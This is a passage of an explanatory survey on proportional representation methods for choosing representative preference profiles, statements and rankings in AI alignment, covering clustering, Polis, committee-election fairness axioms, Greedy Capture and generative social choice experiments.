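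The evidence for clustering is weaker in language models. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 annotators of text summaries into two clusters. The clusters' reward models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single pooled model. Guessing would score 50%, so none of the models had learned much, and clustering improved accuracy by only about one point. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also warn that clustering relies on stable, coherent groups, whereas real users' preferences can shift.

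### Clustering written profiles

Sorensen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a few profiles can represent many people. They had a language model write a text profile of each person from that person's past ratings, then measured how much the profile improved predictions of the person's other ratings, compared with knowing nothing about the person. On four large datasets, the profiles gave over 70% of the improvement that came from showing the predicting model the past ratings themselves.

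To cluster the raters, they randomly chose 100 of these profiles as candidates. A model predicted how a person with each profile would rate every item, so they could calculate how badly each candidate fitted each rater. Their algorithm starts with k candidates and replaces them one at a time with whichever candidate most reduces the total error, until no replacement helps. This resembles k-medoids, with prediction error in place of distance. Raters again don't need to have seen the same items. Because the error adds up over ratings, a person who rated 50 items counts ten times as much as one who rated five.

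The results varied by subject. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information about raters on DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and 51% on the political survey OpinionQA. On both, eight clusters did about as well as giving every rater their own profile. On the other two large datasets, a hate speech dataset and ValuePrism, clusters kept at least 20% but were much less predictive. ValuePrism is an odd test of clustering people because Sorensen and colleagues treated each written value, right or duty in it as a separate rater.

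Clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic attribute. Two clusters beat country on DICES, and four beat religiosity on the hate speech data and political ideology on OpinionQA. The OpinionQA clusters largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives even though the algorithm had no demographic data. On DICES, the four clusters cut across every demographic group. Two clusters separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people with a low one, a difference that demographic quotas would have missed. On OpinionQA, however, a rater's full set of demographic attributes was more informative than their text profile.

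### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, an open-source website for large public consultations, clusters people while they are still taking part. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the calculation in *Polis*. The software codes the votes as +1, −1 and 0, fills each blank with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then reduces the table of votes to two dimensions with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes vary most.

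Filling in missing votes with averages draws people who voted on few statements towards the middle of this map. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the middle by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the middle. It then runs k-means with two to five groups and chooses the number with the best silhouette score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no one "right way" to find such groups. It defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, though limited in the patterns it can detect.

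Polis uses the groups to measure agreement. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. A statement that one group rejects therefore scores low even if nearly everyone in the other groups agrees with it.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this score to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, selected to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, who cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained, so more than four-fifths of the possible votes were blank. Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members (92 more people in total than the paper reports recruiting). The researchers took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

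A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 65% of the smaller group would have had 88% support overall, but its score of 0.65 would have excluded it. A statement with 86% support in both groups would have scored 0.74 and been included. The two groups had equal power despite their sizes, and either could block a statement by withholding enough support. This protects a minority that forms its own cluster but not one that k-means merges with a larger group. The score also depends on the number of groups. With 90% support in every group, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five, so a change in the silhouette result could remove a principle even if nobody had stopped supporting it.

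Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on a constitution written by Anthropic, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and language. But its answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points further from Americans' own, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. They think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

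### Farthest-point selection

*Farthest-point selection* chooses profiles only for coverage, regardless of how many people are near each one. It repeatedly adds the person whose nearest selected profile is farthest away. If we start from the 12 people's average, 34, it picks someone at 105, then someone at 0, then someone at 95. When the starting point is itself a member of the panel, the largest distance from anyone to their nearest panel member is at most twice the smallest that any panel of that size could achieve.

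Poole and Jahanbakhsh used this method to choose their 152 test profiles. They described each of 959 respondents by 20 numbers, which were the 19 Schwartz value scores and the variance of those scores. The variance is high for people with a few dominant values and low for people who care about everything equally. They standardised the numbers and gave the variance three times the weight of any one value. They then grouped respondents by their highest-scoring value and selected eight from each group by farthest-point selection, starting from the average of the whole sample.

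That weight of three makes the variance count as much as nine values, because Euclidean distance squares each gap. The variance then makes up about a third of the typical squared distance between two people. This assumes the weight was applied after standardising, since standardising afterwards would cancel it. The method also selects the most extreme profiles in each group, including any that come from careless answers.

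Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that their methods for adapting answers to a user's values worked least well for people who most valued power, status and achievement. If such people are rare, a panel that matched the population might have included too few of them to reveal the problem.

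## Committee rules that guarantee seats to large groups

Clustering gave two of the three seats to four cautious people because its formula depends on distances and doesn't set how many people each seat should represent. Committee rules, which come from the theory of elections with several winners, do set this number. With n people and k seats, they guarantee some representation to every group of at least n/k people who agree closely enough. For 12 people and three seats, the minimum group size is four.

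### Approval voting and justified representation

In an approval election, each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, and a rule picks k winners. The candidates can be people, written profiles or statements (an "agree" vote on Polis is an approval of a statement). Suppose 12 voters have three seats to fill and vote like this:

| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| Four | A, B and C |
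| Four | A, B and D |
| Four | E and F |

Picking the three candidates with the most approvals can leave the last four voters, a third of the electorate, without a candidate they approve of. A and B have eight approvals each, and the other candidates tie for the third seat, so this happens if C wins the tie.

*Justified representation* (JR) rules this out. Whenever n/k voters approve a common candidate, at least one of them must approve somebody on the panel. This applies to every such group, so when n/k is four, at most three supporters of any candidate can be left with nobody they approve on the panel.

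JR never promises a group more than one seat. Two stronger requirements do, for any group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates:

- *Proportional justified representation* (PJR): at least ℓ panel members must each have the approval of someone in the group.
- *Extended justified representation* (EJR): at least one person in the group must approve at least ℓ panel members.

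| Panel | JR | PJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | no | no | no |
| A, E, F | yes | no | no |
| C, D, E | yes | yes | no |
| A, B, E | yes | yes | yes |

Eight voters all approve A and B, so ℓ is 2 for them. On the panel A, E, F, they approve only A. The panel C, D, E has two members that some of these voters approve, but each voter approves only one of the two.

The *core* is an even stricter requirement. A panel is in the core if no group of voters can object to it. A group can object by naming a set of candidates if it has at least n/k members for each candidate named and every member approves more of the named candidates than of the panel's members. The eight voters can object to the panel C, D, E by naming A and B, but no group can object to A, B, E.

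Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that every approval election has a panel in the core, which settled the field's central open question. They also give an algorithm that finds such a panel in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the election. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, and the theorem has a formal proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

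The proof uses imaginary payments. Each voter has a budget of 1, pays something to the panel members they approve, and keeps a reserve at least as large as their biggest payment. No panel member may collect more than n/k, and the supporters of any losing candidate must together hold less than n/k in reserve. For the panel A, B, E, the first eight voters can each pay 1/3 to A and 1/3 to B and keep 1/3, and the other four can each pay 1/2 to E and keep 1/2. A and B then collect about 2.7 each, and E collects 2. The supporters of C hold about 1.3 in reserve, as do those of D, and the supporters of F hold 2. All these totals are below n/k, which is 4 here.

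If such payments exist, no group can object. Suppose a group proposes rival candidates, and each member approves more of them than of the current panel. Suppose also that each member pays the same as before for any approved candidate already on the panel, and their whole reserve for each approved newcomer. Each member then gains at least one more approved candidate than they lose, and each newcomer costs them at least as much as a candidate they lost, so each member pays at least 1 in total. But no candidate can collect more than n/k, and newcomers collect less, so the group must have fewer than n/k members per proposed candidate, which is too few to claim that many seats.

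### Turning distances into approvals

Few developers will ask people to approve profiles one by one, but a developer with a distance formula can compute approvals. In *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, Kellerhals and Peters (2023) treat each person as approving every candidate within a given radius. No single radius is right, so they require a panel to satisfy JR at every radius, a condition they call *metric JR*.

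Suppose a profile can have any caution score. At radius 0, people approve only their own score. The four people at 0 share a candidate and so do the four at 1, so seats must go to 0 and 1. The pairs at 95 and 105 are too small to be guaranteed a seat. At radius 5, all four cautious people approve 100, so at least one of them must have a profile within 5 points of their own score. The panel 0, 1 and 100 passes, as do 0, 1 and 95 and 0, 1 and 90, because 90 is five points from the people at 95.

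All four cautious people are closer to 97 than to 90, so 90 is an odd choice. Metric JR permits it because the rule compares the best-served group member's distance to the panel with the worst-served member's distance to the alternative. A stricter test compares each person's distance to the panel with that same person's distance to the alternative.

### Blocking coalitions

Chen and colleagues' stricter test is whether a panel has a *blocking coalition*, a group of at least n/k people who are all closer to the same candidate profile than to any profile on the panel. A panel with no blocking coalition is in the core for clustering. Only groups that claim one seat need to be checked. If a larger group claims several, dividing its members by their nearest new profile leaves at least one part with n/k or more people.

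Four people are enough to block the k-means answer of 0.5, 95 and 105. The four at 0 can propose a profile at 0, which cuts their distance from half a point to zero, and the four at 1 can do the same with a profile at 1. No group can block 0, 1 and 100. The eight people at 0 and 1 already have exact matches, and the other four would need a profile less than five points from both 95 and 105, which is impossible because those positions are ten points apart.

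The core depends on how many people would gain from a change, not on how much they would gain. Replacing the k-means answer with 0, 1 and 100 leaves eight people half a point closer to their nearest profile and four people five points farther away, so the total distance rises from 4 to 20. The cautious pairs would have to share a seat even if they were a thousand points apart. Chen and colleagues prove that in some populations every core panel is arbitrarily bad by the standards of k-means, k-medians and k-center.

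That suits a voting panel better than it suits a menu of models. The core also protects against careless or dishonest respondents, since one person with wild answers can't take a seat that a group of n/k people needs.

### Greedy Capture

Chen and colleagues' algorithm for building a panel, Greedy Capture, works as follows:

1. Start with a ball of radius 0 around every candidate profile, and grow all the balls at the same speed.
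2. When a ball contains at least n/k of the remaining people, put its profile on the panel and remove those people.
3. Keep growing the balls around chosen profiles, and remove anyone they reach.
4. Stop when nobody remains.

With the 12 people, the balls at 0 and 1 start with four people each, so both profiles get seats immediately. The third seat is not filled until the radius reaches 5, when the ball around 100 contains all four cautious people. The panel is then 0, 1 and 100. If only actual members can serve, the radius has to reach 10, and the third seat goes to someone at 95 or 105.

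The algorithm removes at least n/k people each time it chooses a profile, so it never fills more than k seats. The result always satisfies metric JR, because the algorithm would have chosen any profile with n/k remaining people in its ball. Unlike a quota, the method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which groups deserve protection.

### Why the core can be empty

Greedy Capture found a core panel for the 12 people, but some populations don't have one. Chen and colleagues prove this with six people and three seats. Three of the people have these distances to three candidate profiles:

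| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The other three have the same distances to three profiles of their own, extremely far away. The seat threshold is two. Two trios share three seats, so one trio gets at most one nearby profile. If that profile is X, persons 1 and 2 can both halve their distance by switching to Z. If it is Z, persons 1 and 3 can halve theirs by switching to Y, and if it is Y, persons 2 and 3 can halve theirs by switching to X. The majority preferences form a cycle, as in the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

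So the best guarantee a developer can make for every population is approximate. A panel is *ρ-proportional* if no group of n/k people can find a profile that is more than ρ times closer to each of them than their nearest profile on the panel. The six-person example shows that no method can always achieve a ρ below 2. Greedy Capture always achieves 1 + √2, or about 2.414.

To see why, suppose a group of n/k people would all prefer a profile y that has no seat, and let r be the distance from y to the group's furthest member. When the balls reached radius r, the ball around y covered the whole group. But y didn't win a seat, so the ball around some chosen profile x must already have reached some member i of the group. Let d be the distance from i to y.

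Person i is within r of x, so switching to y brings i closer by a factor of at most r/d. The furthest member is at most r + d + r from x, going by way of y and i, so switching brings that member closer by a factor of at most 2 + d/r. With z = r/d, the two limits are z and 2 + 1/z. The first rises with z and the second falls, and they are equal at z = 1 + √2, so at least one of the two people gets closer by a factor of at most 1 + √2.

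For seven years, nobody narrowed the gap between 2 and 2.414 for distances in general, until Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) raised the lower limit to 2.1508 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*. Each trio in the six-person example is an election for one seat in which any majority can object. Cookson, Deltl and Oh prove that any bad example of this kind can be copied to make a bad example with many seats, then use a computer to search for worse circles. Circles through three candidates give a limit of 2. The best examples with five candidates give 2.0775, those with six give 2.1019, and a further computer construction gives 2.1508.

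These examples exclude the people themselves as candidates. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space*, by Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), shows that if everyone in the population is eligible, some panel of real people always achieves a factor of 2, which is the best possible, even if objectors may propose constructed profiles. A panel can therefore be limited to real people without leaving any group of n/k people for whom another profile is more than twice as close to each member.

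ChatGPT generated the proof, and the researchers checked and rewrote it. The proof first allows fractions of seats, for which an exact core solution always exists. It then draws a ball around each person that contains enough fractional seats to make up roughly one whole seat. It goes through the balls from smallest to largest and selects each person whose ball doesn't overlap the ball of anyone already selected. Anyone it skips is within twice their own ball's radius of a panel member. This proves that the panel exists, but nobody knows a fast way to find the fractional solution.

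| Setting | Factor that some panel always achieves | Factor below which no guarantee is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Any distances, any list of candidates | 2.414 | 2.1508 |
| Any distances, everyone is eligible | 2 | 2 |
| Distances along a tree, such as a single scale | 1 | 1 |

The last row applies to the caution scores, so a developer who measures one attribute doesn't have to accept an approximation. With Euclidean distances and profiles that can lie anywhere, Greedy Capture achieves an approximation factor of 2, but running it exactly in that setting can be computationally infeasible.

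### Tests against k-means

These factors describe the worst case. Chen and colleagues also compared their methods with k-means++ on three datasets. Besides Greedy Capture, they tested a heuristic called Local Capture, which starts with a random panel. Whenever n/k people would all be ρ times closer to some other candidate, it replaces the profile that the fewest people use with that candidate. They looked for the smallest ρ at which the swapping stopped.

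On measurements of 150 iris flowers, both Local Capture and k-means++ always found panels in the core. On records of 768 diabetes patients, k-means++ sometimes failed to find one, while Local Capture always achieved a ρ below 1.01. The third dataset, KDD, contains records of computer network traffic, and three of its 23 classes make up 98.3% of the data. On a sample of 100,000 records, k-means++ was 1,000 to 10,000 times worse than Local Capture on ρ, and Local Capture was worse by a similar factor on the k-means objective. Chen and colleagues suspect that extreme outliers were responsible.

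Adding seats eased the conflict considerably. Chen and colleagues combined the two panels for the network data, then removed profiles while keeping ρ within 1.2 times Local Capture's and the cost within 1.5 times that of k-means++. They never needed more than three extra seats for panels of up to ten. None of the datasets records anyone's values, so we can't tell whether a survey of values would give results more like those for the flower data or the network data.

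People might also care who shares their profile. For example, if a developer trains a reward function on each cluster's data, a member's results depend on the other members. In *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026) measure each person's loss as their distance from the profile plus their distance from the furthest person in their cluster. Greedy Capture's guarantee doesn't carry over to this loss, but they prove that some solution always comes within a factor of 3 of the core. On real datasets, their algorithms came close to perfect fairness and were fairer than k-means++, but scored only slightly worse on the usual clustering measures.

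### When one nearby profile is not enough

A core panel can still be very disproportionate. *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space* (Jerrett and Anshelevich, 2025) gives an example with 100 seats, where 1% of people are at 0 and 99% are at 1. A panel with 99 profiles at 0 and one at 1 gives 99% of the population a single seat, but it is in the core because everyone already has a profile at their own position and can't get any closer.

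The same thing can happen to the 12 people with six seats, which lowers the threshold to two people. The panel 0, 1, 95, 95, 105, 105 is in the core, although it gives four of the six seats to a third of the population. If users pick the profile that suits them, the duplicates only waste seats, but if the panel votes, the duplicates let the cautious third outvote everyone else.

*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) repairs this with *proportionally representative fairness* (PRF). Take any group of at least ℓ × n/k people, and let y be the greatest distance between two of its members. At least ℓ panel members must then lie within y of someone in the group, so a more tightly clustered group is guaranteed closer representatives. With six seats, the four people at 0 are twice the threshold of n/k and have no distance between them, so they get two profiles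 at exactly 0. The four at 1 likewise get two profiles at exactly 1, and each cautious pair gets one. The only panel that satisfies PRF is 0, 0, 1, 1, 95, 105, which gives the blunt majority its two-thirds of the seats.

PRF panels always exist, and Aziz and colleagues' algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Like Greedy Capture, it grows balls around candidates, but it reduces people's weights instead of removing everyone a ball reaches. Each person starts with a weight of 1. When the people in a ball have a combined weight of at least n/k, its profile gets a seat and their combined weight falls by n/k. The four people at 0 start with a combined weight of 4, lose 2 when the first profile is chosen, and have 2 left for another. Greedy Capture would remove all four after the first profile, stop with 0, 1, 95 and 105, and leave two seats for the developer to fill at will.

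Aziz and colleagues use a second version of PRF when a developer can choose only from a fixed list of candidates. In this version, a group can claim as many seats as there are candidates within y of all its members, up to ℓ. Kellerhals and Peters show that this is equivalent to requiring PJR at every radius. It guarantees a factor at least as good as Greedy Capture's 1 + √2, so also requiring proportional numbers of seats does not weaken the worst-case guarantee.

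### Total distance and over-representation

When every panel member has a vote, people have reason to care about their distance from all of them. Jerrett and Anshelevich therefore score a panel by adding up the distances from every person to every member. Minimising this total alone can leave a large minority with no seats. If 51% of people are at 0 and 49% are at 1, the panel with the smallest total has every member at 0.

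Jerrett and Anshelevich prove that there is always a PRF panel whose total distance between people and panel members is at most twice the minimum, and that no smaller factor holds in general. For the 12 people and three seats, a panel of three people at 1 has the minimum total, 1,200. The PRF panel 0, 1, 95 has a total of 1,580, about a third more. A panel of 0, 95 and 105, which k-medoids could choose, has a total of 2,036, so it does worse than the PRF panel when people care about every seat.

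PRF ensures that large groups get enough seats, but it doesn't stop small groups from getting too many. Suppose three groups, each one person short of the threshold, surround three people in the middle. PRF allows those three people to take all three seats. Jerrett and Anshelevich add a *no over-representation property*, which applies to any ℓ panel members. If the greatest distance between two of them is D, more than (ℓ − 1) × n/k people must be within D of at least one of them.

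The k-medoids panel narrowly fails this test. Its members at 95 and 105 are ten points apart, so their two seats require more than four people within ten points of either member, and there are exactly four. The panel 0, 1, 95 passes. Jerrett and Anshelevich can always find a panel that has this property, satisfies PRF and has an objective value at most four times the minimum. They use the version of PRF based on distances between group members, because PJR at every radius sometimes conflicts with the new property.

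### Checking a panel from outside

A user or regulator may want to check whether a panel is fair without trusting the method that produced it. For the core, they can do this by dividing each person's distance from the panel by their distance from a given candidate, finding the n/k-th largest ratio, and repeating this for every candidate. The panel's ρ is the largest of the values found, or 1 if none exceeds 1. For example, if someone proposes 95 as an alternative to the panel 0, 1, 100, the ratio is infinite for the two people at 95 but only 5/10 for the two at 105. The fourth-largest ratio is therefore 0.5, so no coalition blocks the panel in favor of 95.

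Checking whether a panel gives groups a proportional number of seats is much harder. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) proves that checking PJR at every radius is coNP-complete, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. An algorithm can build a panel that satisfies the requirement without examining every possible group, but someone checking another person's panel has no such shortcut.

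He and colleagues avoid this problem by strengthening the requirement. In their version, every complaint must centre on one unselected candidate. If ℓ × n/k people are within some radius of that candidate, at least ℓ panel members must be within the same radius of someone in the group. Aziz and colleagues' algorithm also satisfies this stronger requirement. Whether a panel meets it can be checked in polynomial time, but the general method is too slow for large datasets. A faster method takes time proportional to 2^k, which is about a thousand for 10 seats and a billion for 30.

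For larger panels, He and colleagues check only the tightest groups, the ℓ × n/k people nearest to each unselected candidate. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of people multiplied by the number of candidates. A panel that passes can still fail the full requirement, but it satisfies a weaker version that allows panel members to be up to three times as far away.

In approval elections, checking directly whether a panel is in the core is coNP-complete, but the imaginary payments serve as a certificate that it is. Anyone can add them up and confirm that they meet Becker and colleagues' conditions, without knowing how the developer chose the panel.

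Chen and colleagues prove that an outsider can check the core for clustering with a random sample of profiles, if the check ignores blocking coalitions that barely exceed the threshold. The required sample size depends on the number of seats and candidates but not on the size of the population. It can still be large, since the main term in their formula is 100,000 for ten seats and a margin of 10%. The outsider also needs the distance formula, because a panel that is fair when the developer measures answer length in hundreds of words may be unfair when the unit is single words.

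## Writing new profiles to represent a population

The panel 0, 1 and 100 is in the core even though none of the 12 people scores 100. Its third profile is a compromise, five points from each of the four cautious people it represents. Some methods construct every profile this way, as a statement, a ranking or a reward function that may not exactly match anyone's views. This can produce better compromises than choosing existing people as profiles, but there are far too many possible statements to examine one by one. The population has also never seen most of them, so the developer has to predict how people would judge them.

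### Statements written for groups

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, handle both difficulties with two kinds of query to a language model:

- A *generative query* takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement with the highest possible r-th best rating in the group. If r is the size of the group, this is the statement that does most for its least satisfied member. If r is 1, the statement may delight one person and nobody else.
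- A *discriminative query* takes one person and one statement, and returns the rating that the person would give it.

To fill k seats for n people, the procedure repeats three steps:

1. Generate the statement with the highest possible (n/k)-th best rating among the people who remain.
2. Predict everyone's rating of it, and assign it to the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. Remove those people.

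With the 12 people and three seats, n/k is four. Suppose people rate a statement by how close its level of caution is to their own. The first two rounds produce statements at 0 and 1, each of which exactly matches the views of four people. The third statement must represent the people at 95 and 105, so it is at 100. Greedy Capture gives the same panel. With six seats, though, this procedure removes only two people per statement, so it produces 0, 0, 1, 1, 95 and 105, the panel that proportionally representative fairness requires.

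If the model answers both queries perfectly, the panel satisfies *balanced justified representation* (BJR), a stronger form of justified representation. BJR requires that n/k people can be assigned to each statement without leaving any group of at least n/k people who all rate their assigned statements below some level and all rate the same other statement at or above that level.

To prove this, consider any n/k people who would all rate some statement at least 5, and the first round in which the procedure removes one of them. The whole group was still there when the round began, so the query could have returned the group's favoured statement. The statement it did return must therefore have at least n/k ratings of 5 or more. The procedure removes the n/k people with the highest ratings, so the removed member rates their own statement at least 5, and the group has no valid complaint.

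Fish and colleagues wanted each person to have one statement that fits them well, which some older committee requirements don't encourage. Suppose two people share two seats. Each has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate each of two vaguer statements 2. If satisfaction adds up across the panel, each person gets 4 from the vague pair and only 3 from the specific pair. The version of extended justified representation for added-up ratings therefore rules out the specific pair. BJR counts only the statement assigned to each person, so it selects the specific pair.

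### The abortion-policy trial

An early trial of the method was about chatbot personalisation. Fish and colleagues ran another, on abortion policy, in August 2024 for a revised version of the paper. They recruited 100 US residents, matched to the population on gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered questions in their own words and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

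GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, answered the discriminative queries. It predicted a person's next rating from a prompt containing their answers and their ratings of other statements. On ratings left out of the prompt, its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The generative query was harder because GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given group but bad at finding a group that could agree. The researchers therefore had it rate how well each person's views matched 50 points that participants had made, which placed everyone in a 50-dimensional space. They used balanced k-means and nearest neighbours to propose candidate groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

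Of the five resulting statements, three favoured broadly legal abortion, one opposed it in most cases, and one took a position in between. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one to maximise the average rating. Fifty-four people felt "exceptionally" represented by their assigned statement, 30 felt "excellently" represented, and only one gave a rating below "well". The average rating was 5.31 for assigned statements, compared with 2.74 for all the statements participants saw, so participants weren't simply rating everything highly.

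Much of this success might come from the language model rather than the procedure. As a baseline, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 100 sets of answers in one prompt and asked for five statements. That set scored 78, compared with 84 for the procedure's set, and three people were below "well". The researchers also looked for groups with a complaint under BJR, using each set's statements as alternatives to the other's. The largest group with a complaint had five people for the procedure's set and nine for the baseline. A violation requires 20, so this test found none in either set.

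The two sets differ more in content. Three of the procedure's five statements favour legal abortion and are nearly identical. This is roughly proportionate, because about 60 of the original 100 participants preferred example statements of that kind. About eight participants preferred to allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but none of the five statements clearly represents them, because they are too few to be entitled to one. The baseline covers the range of opinions better, since it includes a statement like theirs, but it reflects how many people hold each opinion less accurately, since only two of its five statements favour broad legality without a time limit.

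### Larger populations and imperfect answers

A prompt has room for only so many people, which limits the guarantee. Suppose three statements are chosen to represent 12 people. All 12 approve one popular statement, and each pair also has a statement that only they approve. A generative query that can cover only two people may return their private statement, which suits them just as well as the popular one. Three such statements represent six people and leave the other six without a statement they approve, although all of them approve the popular one. Fish and colleagues prove that queries covering somewhat fewer than n/k people can't guarantee even ordinary justified representation. If queries cover an eighth of the population, the number needed can grow exponentially with n.

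These bad cases require implausibly many statements that each please one arbitrary group and nobody else. If opinions have more structure, random samples of people are enough. Fish and colleagues measure structure by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of people in which every subset has a statement that, at some rating level, appeals to everyone in that subset and nobody else in the set. If people and statements are points in three-dimensional space and people prefer nearby statements, the VC dimension is 4. The required sample size then doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows with k⁴, where k is the number of seats, so doubling the seats multiplies it by at least 16.

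The original guarantee also assumes perfect predictions. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) drops this assumption and replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. With n people and a limit of B words, a statement of c words needs about c × n/B supporters. For example, with 80 people and a limit of 160 words, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. The procedure first looks for statements that enough people would give the top rating, then gradually lowers the required rating.

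The new guarantee weakens as the errors grow. Suppose predicted ratings are never off by more than β, and each generated statement has at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best possible statement would have. The guarantee then covers any group at least 1/γ times the usual size. If all members of such a group would rate some other statement at or above a certain level, at least one of them rates their assigned statement no more than 2β below that level. For example, if β is 1 and γ is 0.8, the group must be 25% larger than usual, and at least one member's rating falls at most two points short. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on 2β in general. However, the bound depends on the largest error, and a single error of three points on a seven-level scale raises 2β to six points, the full range of the scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. The average error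 of 0.93 in the abortion trial is little evidence of whether such errors occur.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with single prompts and with a method that clusters text embeddings and writes a statement for each cluster. The table gives the average rating of people's assigned statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

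| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Clustering | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE did best on every dataset, even though the researchers used the final ratings to find the best assignment for the single prompts but not for PROSE. But on the obesity reviews, a prompt that contained none of the reviews came second, and its gap from PROSE could be due to chance (p = 0.053). PROSE's panels also weren't fully proportional, since between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements the researchers sampled gave some group a valid complaint.

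GPT-4o, not the reviewers or residents, produced these ratings, using a different prompt from the one PROSE uses to predict approval. Boehmer and colleagues found a relatively low correlation between the two prompts' ratings, which makes the test more independent. But both prompts are meant to predict the same people's opinions, so at least one of them must predict them badly. The abortion trial, where real people rated the statements, is much better evidence for the general approach.

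In both systems, a language model writes the statements and also predicts who will approve them, so the same bias could affect both steps. Other systems look for a single consensus statement instead of a panel. *Habermolt* (2026) compares ten such methods by who writes the candidate statements and who chooses among them. In the simplest, a language model reads all the opinions and writes the statement in one call. In the version in use, AI agents representing the participants write and rank statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies fairness criteria to each token, or fragment of text, as the model writes.

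For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the finished panel. The organisers would adopt the panel only if none of the participants' statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint. A bad panel could still waste everyone's time, but it would have to pass this test on participants' actual votes before being adopted.

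### Compressing many rankings into a few

Rankings are easier to analyse than statements because the number of possible rankings is finite and nobody has to guess what they mean. Halpern, Liu and colleagues ask when k rankings can stand for n, and propose three requirements. Each applies to any whole number t from 1 to k:

- *Positional proportionality*: if at least t × n/k voters put an option in their top ℓ places, at least t of the panel's rankings must do so too.
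- *Pairwise proportionality*: if at least t × n/k voters rank one option above another, at least t of the panel's rankings must do so too.
- *Proportionality for solid coalitions* (PSC): if at least t × n/k voters have the same set of options at the top, in any order, at least t of the panel's rankings must have exactly that set at the top.

In their example, four voters rank three options. Two voters rank them ABC, one BCA and one CAB. The panel has two rankings, so a group of two voters can claim one of them. The first three panels in the table each satisfy one requirement and fail the other two.

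| Panel | Positional | Pairwise | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACB, CBA | yes | no | no |
| BAC, CAB | no | yes | no |
| ABC, BAC | no | no | yes |
| ABC, CAB | yes | yes | yes |

The first panel never ranks B above C, although three of the four voters do. The second never puts A first, although two voters do. The third never puts C in the top two places, although two voters do. The requirements are therefore different, but they don't conflict in this case, because the last panel satisfies all of them.

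Positional proportionality is always achievable, and a panel that satisfies it can be built by hand using a table with a column for each ranking and a row for each place. Proportionality determines how often each option must appear in the top row, the top two rows and so on, and the cells are filled from the top in that order. In the example, A must appear once in the top row, and B and C must each appear once in the top two. Each option's second appearance goes in the remaining cells, so the rows are AB, CA and BC. Reading down the columns gives the rankings ACB and BAC. If a column contains the same option twice, Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that rearranging the cells within each row can fix it.

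PSC is also always achievable, and there are efficient algorithms for both. Pairwise proportionality is not always achievable. For every panel size of at least two, and every population with at least two more voters than the panel has rankings, Halpern, Liu and colleagues construct preferences for which no panel of that size works. In their counterexample with four voters and two panel rankings, any choice of the first ranking leaves requirements for the second that form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, which no ranking can satisfy.

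That counterexample uses 24 options. An exhaustive search found that four voters with up to seven options always have a suitable panel of two, so failures may be rare in practice. A suitable panel is also guaranteed if preferences have enough structure. For example, some panel satisfies all three requirements at once if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie on a line, such as from blunt to cautious, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite in either direction.

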